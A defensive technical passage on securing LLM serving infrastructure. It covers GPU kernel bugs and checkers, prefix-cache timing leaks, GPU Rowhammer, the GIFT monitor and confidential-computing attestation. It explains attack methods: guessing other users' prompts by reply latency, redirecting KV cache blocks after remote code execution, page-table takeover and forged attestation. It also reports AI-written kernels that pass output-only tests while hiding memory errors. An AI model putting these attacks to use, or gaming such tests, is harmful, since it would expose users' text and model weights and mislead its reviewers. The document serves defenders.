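In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for bugs by generating unusual combinations of sizes and settings for 13 kinds of operation, such as convolution and matrix multiplication. They found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those, all in PyTorch, corrupted memory or read the wrong data without an error message. The researchers traced one of the five to cuSPARSE, an NVIDIA library.

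A chat client probably couldn't trigger most of these bugs. One test specified an output more than 67 million columns wide, and most of the operations are more common in image processing than in text generation. But an engine that accepts images or video should check the size of each input before passing it to a GPU kernel.

*CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and colleagues, 2026) translates GPU programs into CPU programs, for which better testing tools exist. It found 122 problems in common benchmarks: 15 crashes in GPU kernels, 40 crashes in the surrounding host code, and 67 hangs. The translation needs source code, so developers can use it on an engine's own GPU kernels but not on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

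Both kinds of testing need a tool that detects errors. GPU-Fuzz uses NVIDIA's standard tool, Compute Sanitizer, which misses many of them. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 small programs, each with one deliberate error. Compute Sanitizer's memory checker caught 18 of the 144 errors within its scope.

The checker recognizes an overflow that passes through unused memory, but it misses one that lands directly in another buffer in use, such as the write to index 5,000. The result of 18 out of 144 may understate the share of real bugs the tool catches, because the suite deliberately includes many rare variants. Still, a clean result from Compute Sanitizer is weak evidence that a GPU kernel can't damage the weights.

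### Checks while the engine runs

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) describes checks that run during normal operation and compare memory accesses with a record of where each block of GPU memory starts and how large it is. A small cache on the GPU keeps the checks fast by holding the most recent records. The average slowdown was 2.3%, compared with 29% for an older method that uses only software.

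GPUArmor catches every overflow into a neighbouring block of memory. In some other cases it compares short tags. Only 126 tags are available, so a wrong access has a 1 in 126 chance of matching, and GPUArmor detects 99.2% of these accesses. Operators can't use it yet because it needs new hardware. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, measured its speed in a simulator, and none of their 28 main test programs was a language model.

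Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the memory checks in *CuSafe* on real programs, including two Llama models. The checks slowed the programs by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. That slowdown may be too much for a busy service, but is acceptable for a test server or one machine that receives a small share of the requests.

GPUArmor can't detect boundaries inside a single block that a program has divided up itself. This is a serious gap for an engine, because PyTorch divides its blocks among tensors and vLLM divides its KV cache among requests. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a checker for KV caches that records which requests may read or write each cache block and reports a violation when the GPU kernel makes the access. Without such a check, the error might appear only as a strange reply many requests later. An engine could keep similar records for its weights.

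Before a GPU kernel returns from a function or makes an indirect jump, Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard checks that the destination is allowed. This can stop an attacker from running injected code. In a test with 77 compiled programs, WarpGuard examined 51,621 places where a program's flow could change, but it could protect only those whose permitted destinations it could work out. WarpGuard doesn't check ordinary reads and writes, and overwriting a weight doesn't change where the program goes next, so it wouldn't detect the change.

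### Where GPU kernels come from

An attacker who can supply a GPU kernel doesn't need a memory error to reach the weights, because the engine gives every GPU kernel access to them. For most operators, the origin of their GPU kernels therefore matters more than the attacks described above. A typical installation gets its GPU kernels from at least four places.

| Origin | Examples | How the GPU kernels arrive | What the operator can do |
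|---|---|---|---|
| GPU manufacturer | cuBLAS, cuDNN | compiled, without source code | fix the version and check its hash |
| Framework and engine | PyTorch, vLLM | usually compiled from public code | build from a known version |
| Other packages | FlashInfer | compiled, or as code to compile locally | fix the version and block downloads |
| Compilation at start-up | `torch.compile`, Triton | generated on the serving machine | protect the compiler and the cache |

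The source code doesn't show exactly what will run. NVIDIA's compiler translates CUDA code first into PTX, an intermediate language, and then into instructions for a particular GPU. As Santos-Grueiro notes, the second step determines which function calls remain and where the return addresses go. A reviewer therefore has to approve a particular compiled file as well as its source.

GPU kernels compiled at start-up are the hardest to control because they don't exist until the engine runs on a suitable GPU. vLLM saves them in cache folders, and an attacker could take over a GPU worker by altering these folders, as described in the first section.

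| Cache | Default location | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.compile` | `~/.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache/` | compiled models and Triton GPU kernels |
| FlashInfer tuning | `~/.cache/vllm/flashinfer_autotune_cache/` | tuning settings |
| Triton, if the first cache is off | `~/.triton/cache` | Triton GPU kernels |

An operator can move the first two with `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT`. Setting `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1` turns off the first, but Triton then uses its own folder. Only the engine's account should be able to read or write any of these folders, including Triton's.

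The safest approach is to fill the cache on a build machine with the same GPU model, driver and software as the server. The operator hashes the cached files there and signs the list of hashes, as for the model files. Before each engine start, a program outside the engine restores the cache and checks the hashes. The operator has to repeat this after every change to the engine or driver.

### GPU kernels written by AI systems

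AI systems can now write GPU kernels that are faster than the standard ones. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) examines a kernel that a language model improved over 13 rounds to about 1.8 times the speed of PyTorch's version.

Such a system typically proposes some code, runs it on sample inputs, compares the output with that of a simple reference version, and measures the speed. It then uses the results to write the next version. The comparison covers only the output, so a stray write elsewhere in memory doesn't count as a mistake. Removing a bounds check can improve the score if all the test sizes fit.

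*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* gives an example of wrong code that passes its tests. The code has 64 threads read from a 48-element array in shared memory, so the last 16 threads read past the end. On the three GPU generations the researchers tried, those reads returned zeros and nothing crashed. Compute Sanitizer may not report the error either, and a future GPU could behave differently.

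*KernelArmor* (2026) describes an AI-optimized GPU kernel with a race condition. Two groups of threads use the same cache entry if two tokens have the same position number. If one group reads and clears the entry before the other reads it, the second group gets zeros. Every access is within bounds, and standard tools don't detect the conflict. A test in which all positions differ would never reveal it. This GPU kernel calculates gradients, which an engine needs only for training, but GPU kernels that update a KV cache could contain the same mistake.

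A second GPU kernel in *KernelArmor* adds a bias (a list of numbers), loading eight numbers at a time without checking the list's length. If the list had 4,100 numbers, the GPU kernel would need 513 loads, which cover 4,104 numbers, so the last load would also read four numbers that belong to something else. The error would not appear with 4,096 numbers or any other multiple of eight, and many models use such sizes.

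Human programmers make these mistakes too, but an AI system can produce many more versions of a kernel than a person can read, and it selects them for speed. The review should therefore rely on tests designed to expose memory errors, not just tests for correct output.

| Requirement | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| written limits on sizes, alignment and repeated positions, which the calling code enforces | inputs that nobody tested |
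| tests with sizes just above and below multiples of eight | missing checks at the end of a buffer |
| many runs with repeated positions | results that depend on timing |
| known values directly before and after each buffer, checked after the run | stray writes nearby |
| two runs with different values around the buffers | stray reads that change the output |
| Compute Sanitizer and a second detector, such as CuSafe | errors that one tool misses |
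| a proof that the GPU kernel matches the reference, where possible | wrong results on untested inputs |

The checker in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* can produce such proofs for some GPU kernels. The reviewer still has to confirm that the proof rules out writes outside the output buffer and that its assumptions match how the engine calls the kernel.

All this testing should run on a machine without private weights. Once the reviewer approves the GPU kernel, the operator compiles it from the reviewed source, records the compiled file's hash and builds the file into the engine's image. The AI system that wrote the kernel shouldn't be able to change the tests, the approved file or the list of hashes. A monitor, covered in the next section, can enforce the approval while the engine runs by launching only registered GPU kernels.

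The operator can also check the weights, since they should not change while the engine serves requests. The engine computes a checksum of the weights in each GPU right after loading them, then recomputes it at intervals and compares the two. The hashes of the model files don't work for this comparison, because the engine may rearrange or convert the weights as it loads them. Reading 17.5 GB at 1 TB per second takes 17.5 milliseconds, so a check every minute would take about 0.03% of the GPU's time. The check would detect stray writes and bits flipped by Rowhammer, a hardware attack described in the next section. But it runs inside the GPU worker, so an attacker who controls that process could report the old checksum.

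## Separating users who share an engine or a GPU

Users who share a serving engine can't launch their own GPU kernels. But the engine keeps their text in one KV cache and reuses parts of it to save time. This reuse can reveal to one user what another has written, even if the engine has no bugs. When separate programs share a GPU instead, the GPU and its driver have to keep the users' memory apart.

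### How a fast answer reveals another user's prompt

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. With *prefix caching*, the engine computes the KV cache for this text once and reuses it. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine divides the prompt into blocks and hashes each block's tokens together with the previous block's hash. If it already has a block with that hash, it reuses that block's KV cache. Two requests can therefore share a block only if everything before it is identical too.

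Reuse shortens the *time to first token* (the wait before a reply begins), which any client can measure. Suppose a support service starts its prompts with "Customer name: John Doe. Account ID: 48291." An attacker sends prompts with different names and looks for an unusually fast reply, which suggests that the engine has recently processed the same text. The attacker then keeps that name and guesses the account number in the same way.

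*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an early report of this problem, found that several commercial services, including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI, shared caches in ways that made such attacks possible. Providers have since limited this sharing. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI shares its cache only within an organization, and that Anthropic recently narrowed its limit from the organization to the workspace. vLLM does not limit cache sharing by default.

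### What the figure of 0.99 means

vLLM's security guide warns that an attacker can recognize cached prefixes of just eight tokens with an ROC AUC of 0.99. To see what this measures, pick at random one request that found its prefix in the cache and one that didn't. The AUC is the probability that the first got the faster reply. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that cached prefixes always give faster replies. GitHub Advisory Database's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reports 0.571 for one token and 0.99 for eight.

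Even at 0.99, a single round of measurements may not be enough. If one of 1,000 guesses is right, then on average

999 × (1 − 0.99) ≈ 10

wrong guesses will look faster than the right one. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* found that a few repeated trials make detection much more accurate. But each trial puts the guess itself into the cache, so the attacker has to push it out with unrelated requests before trying again. This probably pushes out the victim's copy too, so repetition works best against text that the victim sends often.

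The test behind the figure also favoured the attacker. It ran a 70-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU, using an old version of vLLM with the block size reduced to 2 tokens. vLLM caches only full blocks, which usually hold 16 tokens. At that usual size, an eight-token match saves no time, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

Larger blocks also make guessing harder, because the attacker has to guess all the unknown tokens in a block at once. If a block contains two unknown tokens with 1,000 plausible values each, that can take 1 million guesses (1,000 × 1,000). An engine that matches prefixes token by token lets the attacker confirm the first token before trying the second, which takes at most 2,000 guesses. SGLang's prefix tree allows this kind of matching.

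Pennas and colleagues found that the time difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs. It was negligible with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. Under heavy load, queueing delays hide the difference almost completely, but an attacker can wait until the load drops.

The attack only confirms guesses, so predictable secrets are at the greatest risk. Pennas and colleagues found personal information in 19% to 27% of the prompts in three chat collections. A small language model that stood in for the attacker's guessing program recovered 23% to 53% of these secrets.

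### Cache salts and their cost

vLLM's remedy is the *cache salt*, an optional value that a client can attach to a request. vLLM mixes it into the hash of the first block, which changes the hashes of all later blocks too. Only requests with the same salt can then reuse each other's blocks. The advisory lists the flaw (CVE-2025-46570) as fixed in version 0.9.0, but vLLM doesn't use salts by default, so upgrading alone doesn't close the leak.

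In the example installation, the harness should create a random 256-bit salt for each user and add it to all of that user's requests. A user name would be a poor salt because others could guess it. The harness also has to discard any salt that clients send, since vLLM treats everyone with the same salt as one group. Colleagues who are allowed to read each other's documents can share a salt, and therefore a cache.

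vLLM's documentation is inconsistent about the cost. The page on prefix caching promises protection "without compromising performance", but the security guide says that salts make the cache less efficient. The guide is right whenever users have text in common. Suppose 100 users share a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, which fills 125 blocks. In the 80-layer model from the first section, each block takes about 5.2 MB, so one copy of the prompt needs about 655 MB. With a salt for each user, the engine computes the prompt 100 times, and the copies take up 65.5 GB if they all stay in the cache.

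The eight GPUs in the example could hold that much, since each has about 60 GB left after loading its share of the weights. But the copies would leave less room for conversations. A service with thousands of users couldn't keep all the copies, so many requests would wait while the engine processed the same instructions again.

Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that isolating users raised the median time to first token by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. For smaller models, the wait grew several-fold as load rose. These workloads had a lot of shared text, so isolation should slow responses much less when users share only a short system prompt.

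Two research systems try to avoid the slowdown of full isolation by sharing cached blocks selectively. CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues built on vLLM, records who created each block. When a second user reuses a block, the system flags it, and from then on users can't reuse the blocks after it that someone else created. This keeps common instructions shared while isolating the private text that follows them. Compared with full isolation, CacheSolidarity increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%.

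CacheSolidarity doesn't protect secrets in the first block, or secrets that an attacker guesses correctly on the first try, before the system has flagged anything. In tests on four datasets, the first try succeeded for about 3% of the prompts that contained secrets.

Mirage leaves the cache shared and delays replies instead. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same prefix, which ordinary users rarely do. Mirage counts these continuations, and once they exceed a limit, it delays the whole reply so that a cached prefix looks like an uncached one. In tests with three models, three known attacks then did little better than guessing. Some of the first probes still succeed. Pennas and colleagues also warn that attackers have often found ways to amplify the small timing differences that such delays leave.

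For the example installation, with its several users, per-user salts are simpler than either system and leave fewer gaps.

Salts don't fully prevent a more direct leak through images and other media. A client can label a media item with an identifier, which vLLM uses to find the item in its caches without hashing the file. If two clients use the same identifier for different images, vLLM gives both clients results from whichever image arrived first. An attacker who knows another user's identifier can therefore ask questions about that user's image. Salts separate the KV cache blocks, but not the two caches for processed media in which vLLM also uses the identifier. The harness should either remove these identifiers, so that vLLM hashes the file instead, or replace them with random ones.

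### Time-slicing, MIG and whole GPUs

An operator can run several programs on one GPU in different ways. With *time-slicing*, the programs take turns on the processing units, but their data stays in the GPU's memory throughout. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) runs GPU kernels from several programs at once. In both cases, page tables and the GPU driver keep the programs out of each other's memory.

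*Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG), a feature of some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, divides the hardware into partitions. Each partition has its own processing units and its own share of memory and cache, so a program in one has much less influence on the others. The separation isn't perfect. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Zhang, Allen and others that challenged MIG's isolation by studying the small caches in which a GPU keeps recent address translations.

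The strongest option is to give each user or program whole GPUs.

| Arrangement | What programs share | What keeps them apart | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | processing units in turn, memory chips, driver | page tables | one team's own programs |
| MPS | processing units at the same time, memory chips, driver | page tables | one team's own programs |
| MIG | the chip, some address-translation hardware, usually the driver | hardware partitions and page tables | small models from teams in one organization |
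| Whole GPUs in containers | driver and operating-system kernel | separate GPUs | programs with similar privileges |
| Whole GPUs in virtual machines | hypervisor | separate GPUs and drivers | private weights, or customers who don't trust each other |

Giving a small model a whole GPU wastes most of it. A speech recognizer, for example, may need only 5 GB of an 80 GB GPU. MIG is a sensible compromise for such a model if the other workloads on the GPU are fairly trustworthy. A large language model gains little from sharing, because the engine fills the memory left over from the weights with KV cache. The example installation runs a single large model, so it loses little by using whole GPUs.

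### Data left in GPU memory

A program that releases GPU memory may leave data there that the next program can read. Lin and colleagues mention earlier attacks that recovered web pages and the outputs of machine-learning models this way. A serving engine could leave behind users' text and parts of the weights.

Inside an engine, a finished conversation can also stay in GPU memory until the engine needs the space. When a request ends, vLLM puts its KV cache blocks in a queue for reuse, and none of the steps in vLLM's description erases them. Other clients can't request these blocks, but an intruder in the GPU worker can read them, and so can a faulty GPU kernel that uses the wrong address.

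Erasing blocks after every request would protect finished conversations but use some memory bandwidth. An operator can also restart the engine between groups of users, but then has to know whether the driver clears memory before giving it to another process. A simple test is to run one program that fills most of the GPU's memory with a known pattern and exits, then a second program under another account that searches newly allocated memory for that pattern. The operator should repeat the test after driver updates and for each kind of sharing in use. Someone who rents GPUs should overwrite their memory before returning them, since a stranger may use them next.

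### Rowhammer on GPUs

Page tables can't keep programs apart if an attacker can change the tables. *Rowhammer* makes this possible through a weakness in memory chips, which store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Rapidly rereading one row makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, so a program can change memory it has no permission to write.

GPUHammer, the first bit-flip attack on an NVIDIA GPU, only damaged the accuracy of machine-learning models. GPUBreach, published in May 2026, used bit flips to take over the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's page tables are in GPU memory, and the attack first influences where the driver puts them. A flipped bit then makes one of the attacker's own page-table entries point to another page table. The attacker can then edit that table to reach any address on the GPU.

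In tests on a time-sliced GPU, the researchers read another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also changed a single branch in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which reduced image models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The attack then spread to the CPU, where it gave an ordinary user root access, because the GPU driver trusted data in buffers that the GPU could write to. Turning on the IOMMU did not prevent this, because the driver had deliberately given the GPU access to those buffers.

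NVIDIA recommends *error-correcting code* (ECC) memory as a defence, which stores extra bits that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. GPUBreach worked only with ECC off, but a few months later *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame ECC. Earlier attacks spent much of their time reading decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in protection. GPUThor reads the rows next to its target more often than the decoys, which produces thousands of times as many flips.

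| | GPUBreach | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|
| GPU taken over | RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory | RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory |
| Attacker's starting point | an ordinary program on the GPU | an ordinary program on the GPU |
| ECC | off | on |
| Bit flips per GB with ECC off | 45 | 114,488 |
| Result | access to all GPU memory, then root on the machine | privilege escalation; also about one GPU crash an hour |

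With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same small group of bits. The GPU may "correct" three flips to a wrong value without detecting the error. It detects two flips, but takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running GPU kernels, during which the attacker can use the corrupted data. Each detected error also makes the GPU unusable until it is reset, and recovery on a cloud machine can take up to 20 minutes.

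ECC is still worth having because it makes the attack harder and counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in that count is a reason to stop the programs on the GPU and investigate. On GPUs with GDDR memory, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

Better protection has to come mainly from NVIDIA. The driver could keep page tables away from users' data and check everything it reads from the GPU. Hardware could add a cryptographic code to each page-table entry so that the GPU would detect any change. Operators can disable *unified memory*, which moves data automatically between GPU and main memory. GPUBreach needs this feature to position the page tables, but some programs also depend on it, so operators need to test their engine with it disabled.

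The example installation is less exposed than a shared workstation. Data-centre GPUs with 80 GB typically use HBM, a different type of memory. When GPUBreach appeared, nobody had publicly demonstrated Rowhammer on an HBM GPU, but this could change, since NVIDIA's security notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be vulnerable. GPUBreach lists MPS among the settings where the attack applies and lists MIG as unknown.

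Rowhammer also requires control over GPU kernels, so a client who only sends prompts can't use it directly. An attacker who has already broken into the engine could use it, and might gain root on the machine. The virtual machine in the hardened configuration would keep that root access from extending to the host.

### An engine that never sees its users' text

An intruder in a shared engine can ignore the salts, so salts and separate GPUs don't protect users from the engine they share. GIFT, the research system from the first section, addresses this with a monitor that treats the engine as hostile.

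A list of approved GPU kernels would not be enough to separate users, because a compromised engine can give genuine kernels the wrong addresses. Shi and colleagues showed this with an attack on an ordinary vLLM server. They used a known remote-code-execution flaw, CVE-2025-24357, to replace the function that gives the attention GPU kernel the locations of each request's KV cache blocks. The new version always gave the locations of the first request's blocks. When two simulated users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob at the same time, both got a reply that greeted Alice.

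GIFT combines registration of GPU kernels with encryption and a record of who owns which data:

1. At start-up, the monitor loads the weights and registers every GPU kernel that the model needs.
2. The user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with a key that only the user and the monitor have. It adds a random number to each token first, so identical tokens look different after encryption.
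3. The engine schedules the encrypted requests, assigns them KV cache blocks and asks the monitor to launch a GPU kernel. It has to state who owns each input.
4. The monitor decrypts each input with the stated owner's key. If the engine has named the wrong user, the decryption fails.
5. The monitor checks that the GPU kernel won't mix different users' data. It then launches the kernel and records who owns the output.
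6. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key and returns it to the engine. A special code tells the engine when a reply is complete.

This works because an engine mostly moves users' text around without needing to read it. The monitor alone controls the GPUs, and the engine can call it only through 32 functions.

### Flow rules and ownership records

To check for mixing in step 5, the monitor has to trace each GPU kernel's output to its source. Tracking every instruction as it runs would make the GPU several times slower. People can instead work out a *flow rule* for each kernel in advance, because the kernels in a language model have few branches and do the same thing each time.

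Shi and colleagues give the example of a GPU kernel that adds a bias to each row of a matrix, where each row belongs to one request. Its rule requires the bias to belong to the model and gives each output row the same owner as the input row. For *B* rows of *H* numbers, instruction-by-instruction tracking would take

7 × *B* × *H*

operations, but the rule needs only 2 × *B* + 1. With 32 requests and rows of 8,192 numbers, that is 65 operations instead of about 1.8 million.

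The saving depends on recording ownership by *segment*, a stretch of memory with a single owner. Each block of the KV cache is a segment, as is each row of the matrix above. The monitor marks the weights as belonging to the model. It blocks GPU kernels from reading memory that has no recorded owner, and it deletes the ownership records when the engine releases the memory, so kernels can't read leftover data either.

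The records are small enough for the CPU to check while the GPU works on earlier tasks. If several tasks use the same memory, the monitor makes one wait for another where necessary. Otherwise, one task could replace Alice's data with Bob's after the ownership check but before another task read it.

Under these rules, the attack on Alice and Bob would fail because the monitor would detect that Bob's request pointed to Alice's blocks and would not launch the attention GPU kernel.

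Shi and colleagues wrote the rules by tracing each GPU kernel's data flows by hand. They then translated the kernel into C++ with partly automatic tools and used a program called KLEE to confirm that it had no other flows. Their library covers 29 families of GPU kernels, enough for common models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A new kind of GPU kernel needs a new rule. If its source code isn't available, the developers can only infer the rule from the kernel's behaviour, and they may miss a flow.

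### What GIFT costs

A second version of GIFT, GIFT-CC, also protects users' data from the machine's owner, using confidential-computing hardware. Shi and colleagues built both versions for vLLM and for DistServe, an engine that processes prompts and generates replies in separate stages.

| Configuration | GPU | Largest loss of throughput | Loss compared with confidential computing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
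| GIFT with vLLM | A800 | 4.1% | – |
| GIFT with DistServe | A800 | 2.3% | – |
| GIFT-CC with vLLM | H100 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GIFT-CC with DistServe | H100 | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | H100 | 10.7% | 2.1% |

*Speculative decoding* speeds up an engine by having it draft several tokens with little computation, then check them with the full model. Speculative decoding exchanges more data between the CPU and GPU, which NVIDIA's confidential computing has to encrypt. Encrypting the added data accounts for most of the 10.7%, while GIFT adds about 2%. The monitor and its records also needed up to 1.24 extra processor cores and 130 MB of memory.

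The H100 tests used only one GPU, so they don't show how GIFT-CC would perform with a model spread over eight. Shi and colleagues also don't list prefix caching among the features they turned on. Prefix caching would be difficult to combine with GIFT, because the random numbers in step 2 make the same text look different each time. The engine could recognize a repeated prefix only if the user's device sent the same encrypted tokens again, and different users could never share a cached prefix. An agent that resends a long conversation at every step might therefore lose far more speed than the table shows.

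### Where GIFT's protection ends

GIFT doesn't defend against side channels or guarantee correct answers. A compromised engine could still corrupt a user's replies, or observe when each user is active and how many tokens they send.

The engine also can't do anything that requires reading the text. Tokenization moves to the user's device, and so would detokenization and the parsing of tool calls. If a client asks for JSON, the monitor would have to read the tokens so far to decide which ones may come next, which would make the monitor larger. In the example installation, the harness adds documents to the prompts and carries out tool calls, so it would need every user's key. An attacker who took over the harness could then read everyone's conversations, however well GIFT confined the engine.

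GIFT-CC's security depends not only on its small monitor but also on a reduced Linux system of about a million lines, a GPU driver of 1.4 million lines, and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries. Shi and colleagues argue that CUDA is stable and has had no publicly listed flaws in ten years, but NVIDIA's frequent fixes to the driver make this less reassuring. However, the engine can't send commands to the driver directly, so any flaws in it would be much harder for an intruder to reach.

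Registration should also block most of the attacks on GPU memory described above and in the previous section. An intruder in the engine couldn't launch a hammering program or a GPU kernel that copies weights, because neither would be registered. A registered GPU kernel with a memory error is still dangerous if the analysis didn't detect the error.

Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to protect users' data and make no explicit claim that it keeps weights secret. But GIFT does remove the easiest ways to steal weights, because the engine no longer holds them or controls the GPU, and the operator can store the model files where only the monitor can read them.

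Every reply depends on the weights, so GIFT's flow rules have to let model data pass into data that belongs to a user. Some operations pass it through almost unchanged. For example, the first step of a language model looks up each token in a table of weights and copies the matching row, and under GIFT's rules that copy belongs to the user. An attacker who controlled the engine and also had a user account might ask the monitor to return the copied row encrypted with the attacker's own key. The published rules don't clearly prevent this.

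To protect weights as well, the monitor could let only generated tokens leave the GPU, not intermediate results. This should have little effect on the engine, because GIFT already moves KV cache blocks to the monitor's memory when the GPU runs short of space.

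## Keeping weights unreadable to the host and hard to carry out

An operator can encrypt a model's files on disk, but no known way of computing on encrypted data is fast enough for a large language model. The engine therefore needs readable weights while it runs, and the host's owner can normally copy them from memory, even if the engine is in a virtual machine.

Confidential computing encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the host never receives, which is meant to keep the host from reading the weights. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a matching mode. The weights still have to get into the protected machine without the host reading them on the way.

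### Releasing the key by attestation

The usual solution is to give the host only encrypted files and send the key directly to the protected machine after it passes attestation. The steps below combine the design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with the *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* in NVIDIA's reference architecture.

1. The model's owner builds an image of the virtual machine, with the engine in it, and records the image's hashes, called *measurements*. The owner also encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key server, with a policy that lists the measurements allowed to receive it.
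2. The host starts the virtual machine from the image. The hardware measures the software as it loads, and the GPU starts in its confidential mode.
3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a *nonce*, a random number for one-time use. The machine returns signed reports on its processor, GPU and software, tied to that nonce, along with a temporary public key.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the reports with the policy. It rejects old reports, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, and a GPU in an unapproved state.
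5. The key server encrypts the model key with the temporary public key. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so the host can pass the message on but can't read it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The engine can then accept requests.

Suppose the host's owner adds a line to vLLM that writes the weights to a file. The altered image has a different hash, so the verifier rejects it and the owner still has only encrypted files. Submitting last week's report from an unmodified machine also fails, because it has the wrong nonce.

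The key server is now the obvious target. A cloud company's own key service is the easiest to set up, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker with a stolen administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights elsewhere. A key server on the model owner's premises avoids this, but the owner then needs software that checks attestation reports correctly, which is difficult to write. The key can also be generated inside a protected machine and never leave it, but many such machines have no permanent storage to keep it in. The example installation needs the key only when the engine starts, so its operator can run a separate key server and keep it offline the rest of the time.

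The policy must change with every security update. If it still lists an old image, the host's owner can start that image, pass attestation, and then use a known flaw in the old engine to reach the weights. Given how often vLLM has needed patches, the operator should remove the old measurements as soon as the new image is in service.

### What belongs inside the boundary

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can access readable weights, prompts, replies, KV cache or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary. This includes the engine, with vLLM and TensorRT-LLM named as examples. In the example installation, all ten engine processes belong inside, together with PyTorch, the media decoders, Linux and the GPU driver. The proxy and the harness can stay outside if the operator only wants to protect the weights, but they also need a protected machine if the host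 must not read users' text.

The earlier hardened configuration trusted the host to supply the model disk and the cache of compiled GPU kernels, so it needs some changes here. A hostile host could use the cache to put its own code next to the weights. The cache should be part of the measured image, or a program inside the virtual machine should check it against signed hashes before the engine starts. The same applies to the configuration and chat template.

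Since the engine is inside the boundary, a flaw in it still exposes the weights. An attacker who exploits vLLM's video decoder runs code in the protected machine, where the processor decrypts memory for any program with access to it. Attestation doesn't reveal the break-in, because the attestation report describes the software as it was at start-up. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design does not cover.

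The host's owner is well placed to exploit such flaws because, besides sending requests like any client, the owner can tamper with the network traffic and disks that the virtual machine uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend removing every unnecessary port, program and library from the image. GIFT's confidential version keeps the weights away from the engine altogether.

### The slowdown on current GPUs

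*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models running with confidential computing on and off, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in showing low overhead, but they also report configurations that performed badly.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
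| One GPU, recorded GPU kernels, patched engine | under 1% |
| One GPU, standard SGLang without recorded GPU kernels | 35–39% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, mostly generating text | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The large differences come mostly from how the engine launches GPU kernels. With confidential computing on, every command to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which lengthens a launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of a language model, with 181 launches. Turning on confidential computing lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds when the program launched each kernel separately, but only from 2,500 to 2,589 when it recorded the whole sequence and replayed it with one command. An operator who has turned off this recording in vLLM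 should turn it back on before judging confidential computing too slow.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds further overhead, which matters most for long prompts with short replies. Splitting a model over fewer GPUs reduces it. Each GPU also loses about 700 MB of memory. Loading the weights takes little extra time. The encrypted connection carries about 10 GB per second to each GPU, so 17.5 GB of weights takes 1.75 seconds, and reading them from disk will often take longer.

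The tests leave out attestation, start-up and engines spread over several machines. Such measurements also go wrong easily. One early run showed a 16% slowdown for a workload that really loses 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state, so an operator should restart the machine before each comparison. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than without protection.

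### Attacks on the memory encryption

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt each block of main memory using a secret key and the block's address, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the encrypted memory can therefore tell when a block returns to an earlier value. If a program's memory changes according to the bits of a key the program is using, these repetitions can reveal that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to this repeating ciphertext.

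Both attacks need an *interposer*, a device that the attacker plugs between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM uses it to make several addresses lead to the same place in memory. TEE.fail only records the encrypted traffic. It works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and its equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The TEE.fail attack extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a report forged with these keys passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. The attackers could also run unprotected GPU workloads while passing NVIDIA's attestation. A thief with such a signing key doesn't need to find the weights in memory, because the key server would accept a forged report and send the model key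 to an ordinary machine.

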